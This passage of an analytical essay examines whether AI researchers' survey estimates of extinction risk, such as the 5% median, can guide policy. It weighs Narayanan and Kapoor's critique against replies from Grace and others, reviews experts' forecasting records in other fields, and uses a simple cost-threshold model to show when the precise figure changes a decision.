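1. A government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it acts on a probability, it must be able to explain where the number came from.
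2. A probability can come from the record of similar events, from a reliable model, or from a forecaster's own judgment.
3. Extinction caused by AI has no similar events, or "reference class". Insurers can look up accidents among similar drivers, but past animal extinctions reveal nothing about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.
4. There is no reliable model either. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI risk depends on technology and governance, which nobody knows how to model in this way.
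5. That leaves judgment, which a sceptic could trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions. Nobody can build such a record for extinction.
6. Averaging many judgments need not help, because the forecasters may share the same biases.

The third step is the strongest. AI has caused too few deaths so far to establish a trend, and titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that any trend would describe today's systems instead of the future ones people fear.

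The fifth step rests partly on a calculation that makes the problem look harder than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who gives the true probability of every event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first gets the better score under a logarithmic scoring rule. But in their example the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If both forecast the same events, chance affects their scores in much the same way, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. If those events also all have true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand are enough.

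A tournament on rare events could identify people who habitually overestimate small risks, but it couldn't show that someone who is good at judging the risk of lightning or plane crashes is also good at judging the risk of extinction from AI. The objection therefore still rests on the missing reference class. The XPT's first results are consistent with this, since accuracy on short-run questions had no clear link to views on long-run risk.

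The sixth step concerns shared error. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that it pushes estimates up, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then hear the same message from their colleagues. They also argue that logarithmic scoring raises estimates, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. Scoring can't explain ESPAI's 5%, because nobody scores its respondents. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they hold that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. But that is a principle about government, and it doesn't make an overestimate more likely than an underestimate.

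### Whether policy can do without an estimate

Grace replied to this kind of criticism in October 2025. She argues that policies are bets on the future, so a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. Where no trustworthy model exists, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide.

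The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied experts' forecasts since the 1980s, and the journalist Dan Gardner had made a similar point in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). They wrote that people have to judge probabilities about recessions, revolutions and energy supplies, among other things, even though their methods work badly. But their essay also includes a story that shows a forecast can be needed without being informative. During the Second World War the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young statistician, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. He warned his superiors, who told him that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

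Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose choosing policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay asked why such policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. The reader also noticed that the essay calls restrictions on AI development "likely to increase" existential risk. That claim is itself a probability judgment, and it has no more of a reference class than the estimates the essay rejects. Grace seems right to reply that refusing to state an estimate doesn't remove it from the decision, but it doesn't follow that the survey's estimate is a good one.

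Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, offers another defence in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that explicit probabilities make it possible to hold forecasters accountable. This is a good reason to ask for probabilities about AI's progress, which can be checked against what happens, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of that kind. It is a much weaker reason to ask for probabilities of extinction.

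The two sides are closer on the surveys' other uses. Grace says the surveys matter partly because people often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. If that were true, it would be a strong reason for reassurance, but the surveys show it is false. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the estimates are mostly a signal that some experts consider the risk significant, and write, "If that's all they are, so be it." But they also say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present aggregate numbers. That advice goes too far if it means ignoring what researchers believe.

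Grace, who organised the survey, doesn't defend the 5% as precise either. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a critic of the survey who refused to take it, recommends much the same thing. He told Scientific American that he wants funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

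### How well experts forecast

If the extinction estimates can't be checked, the next best evidence is the record of experts in other fields. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes the best-known study, in which Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. He found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Gardner and Tetlock add that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Experts who drew on many sources and readily admitted doubt did better than those who applied one big idea to everything.

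People often exaggerate this result. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, stress that the original study did not show that experts were no better than chance, and that its main data did not test forecasts beyond five years. They went back to a small set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Lower Brier scores are better.

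| Average Brier score over 5, 10 and 25 years | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries would become declared nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Which borders would change | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists had a clear advantage on questions about nuclear weapons but none on questions about borders. Both groups overestimated nuclear proliferation, but the specialists did so less, even though one might expect people who study proliferation to exaggerate it, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect of AI researchers. The result is mild evidence that expertise can help with distant dangers, but it comes from a few dozen people who had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. A forecaster who meant 0.4% had to write zero, so the study can't show whether experts can tell 0.4% from 5%.

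Other fields give a similar picture:

- **National security.** *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 officials. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true less than 60% of the time.
- **Disease.** *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell within ranges that experts had given a 75% chance of being right. Laypeople did worse.
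- **Social change.** UCLA Anderson Review describes two tournaments in which social scientists' forecasts were, on average, no more accurate than simple methods such as using historical averages.
- **Energy costs.** Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found that models came closer than experts to the costs of 2019. Both underestimated progress in almost every technology.

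The energy forecasts are the closest match for ESPAI's dates, and the forecasters largely shared the same errors. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that experts in 2020 expected future costs to be half what experts had predicted five years earlier. But *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) notes that forecasters have been too pessimistic about renewables and too optimistic about nuclear power.

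Small interventions can reduce overconfidence. Two minutes of training significantly improved the security officials' judgments. In a pilot study on technology forecasts, people who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than people who received none. AI Impacts could try both methods on a random half of its respondents. They would probably help respondents express their uncertainty about dates more accurately, but neither would supply the missing evidence about extinction.

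This record supports giving AI researchers' estimates more weight than laypeople's, while expecting the researchers' ranges to be too narrow. It gives little support to treating the 5% median as a measurement of the risk.

### When precision matters

A rough estimate may still be good enough for a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would remove a fraction r of the risk p of a catastrophe, and society values avoiding that catastrophe at H. The safeguard is worth buying if:

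p × r × H > C, which means p > C / (r × H)

As an illustration, if the safeguard costs $1 billion, removes a tenth of the risk, and H is $10 trillion, the threshold is 0.1%. If it costs $20 billion instead, the threshold is 2%.

| Estimate of the risk | Threshold 0.1% | Threshold 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (ESPAI's median) | Buy | Buy |
| 0.4% (about the XPT superforecasters' median) | Buy | Don't buy |
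| 1 in 30 million (graduates answering in odds) | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The dispute between 0.4% and 5% makes no difference to whether an official should buy the cheap safeguard, so waiting for the experts to settle it wastes time. The decision about the expensive safeguard does depend on which figure is right, so better analysis is worth paying for there. Someone who thinks that one of the two figures is right should buy the expensive safeguard only if they give the 5% figure more than about a 35% chance of being right, because the weighted average then exceeds the 2% needed to justify the purchase.

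Raising H lowers the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people value humanity's whole future so highly that even a tiny risk would justify almost any measure. The survey figure then doesn't affect the conclusion, which would be the same at one in a million as at 5%.

The survey also doesn't measure r, the share of the risk that a particular safeguard would remove. Another reader of their essay compared AI with asteroids, where one can estimate the danger as if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because making a system controllable is part of making it useful. Respondents who answered 5% presumably assumed some precautions. If they were counting on the safeguard under discussion, the risk without it is higher than 5%.

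Sometimes no usable probability exists. For energy research, Trancik and colleagues suggest that funders who can't quantify their uncertainty should often spread their money across all the options until they learn more. That advice suits AI safety research better than a decision on whether to halt AI development, because that decision is hard to split among several options.

### How people quote the results

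According to Scientific American, headlines about the 2023 survey results said, in various wordings, that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That wording presents a median as a consensus. A median of 5% means that at least half of respondents answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less, so a writer can make the same result sound alarming or reassuring by choosing which half to report.

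Coverage of the dates is similarly selective. In Adamczewski's check of articles that cite the survey, all six that gave a single date gave the one for HLMI. If each date had been picked at random, the chance of all six matching would have been 1 in 32. This need not reflect alarmism, since the HLMI question comes first in the paper and had more respondents. But the paper's abstract gives both dates, in consecutive sentences, and a reader who sees only 2047 won't learn that a nearly equivalent question produced 2116.

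Adamczewski recommends summarizing the forecast with two points on the curve, such as the years with a 20% and an 80% chance, along with the range of opinion, and never with only the year with a 50% chance. His suggested wording for very short summaries leaves out the range, even though the disagreement is one of the survey's clearest findings.

A fair sentence names who answered and when, describes the event as the question did, identifies the number as a median or an average, and includes both the spread of answers and the effect of another wording. It is possible to fit all of this in:

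- In October 2023, researchers who had published at six leading AI venues gave a median 5% chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but nearly half of them said 10% or more, and a narrower question got a median of 10%.
- In the same survey, researchers' widely differing forecasts averaged out to a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a similar question about every occupation gave 2116.
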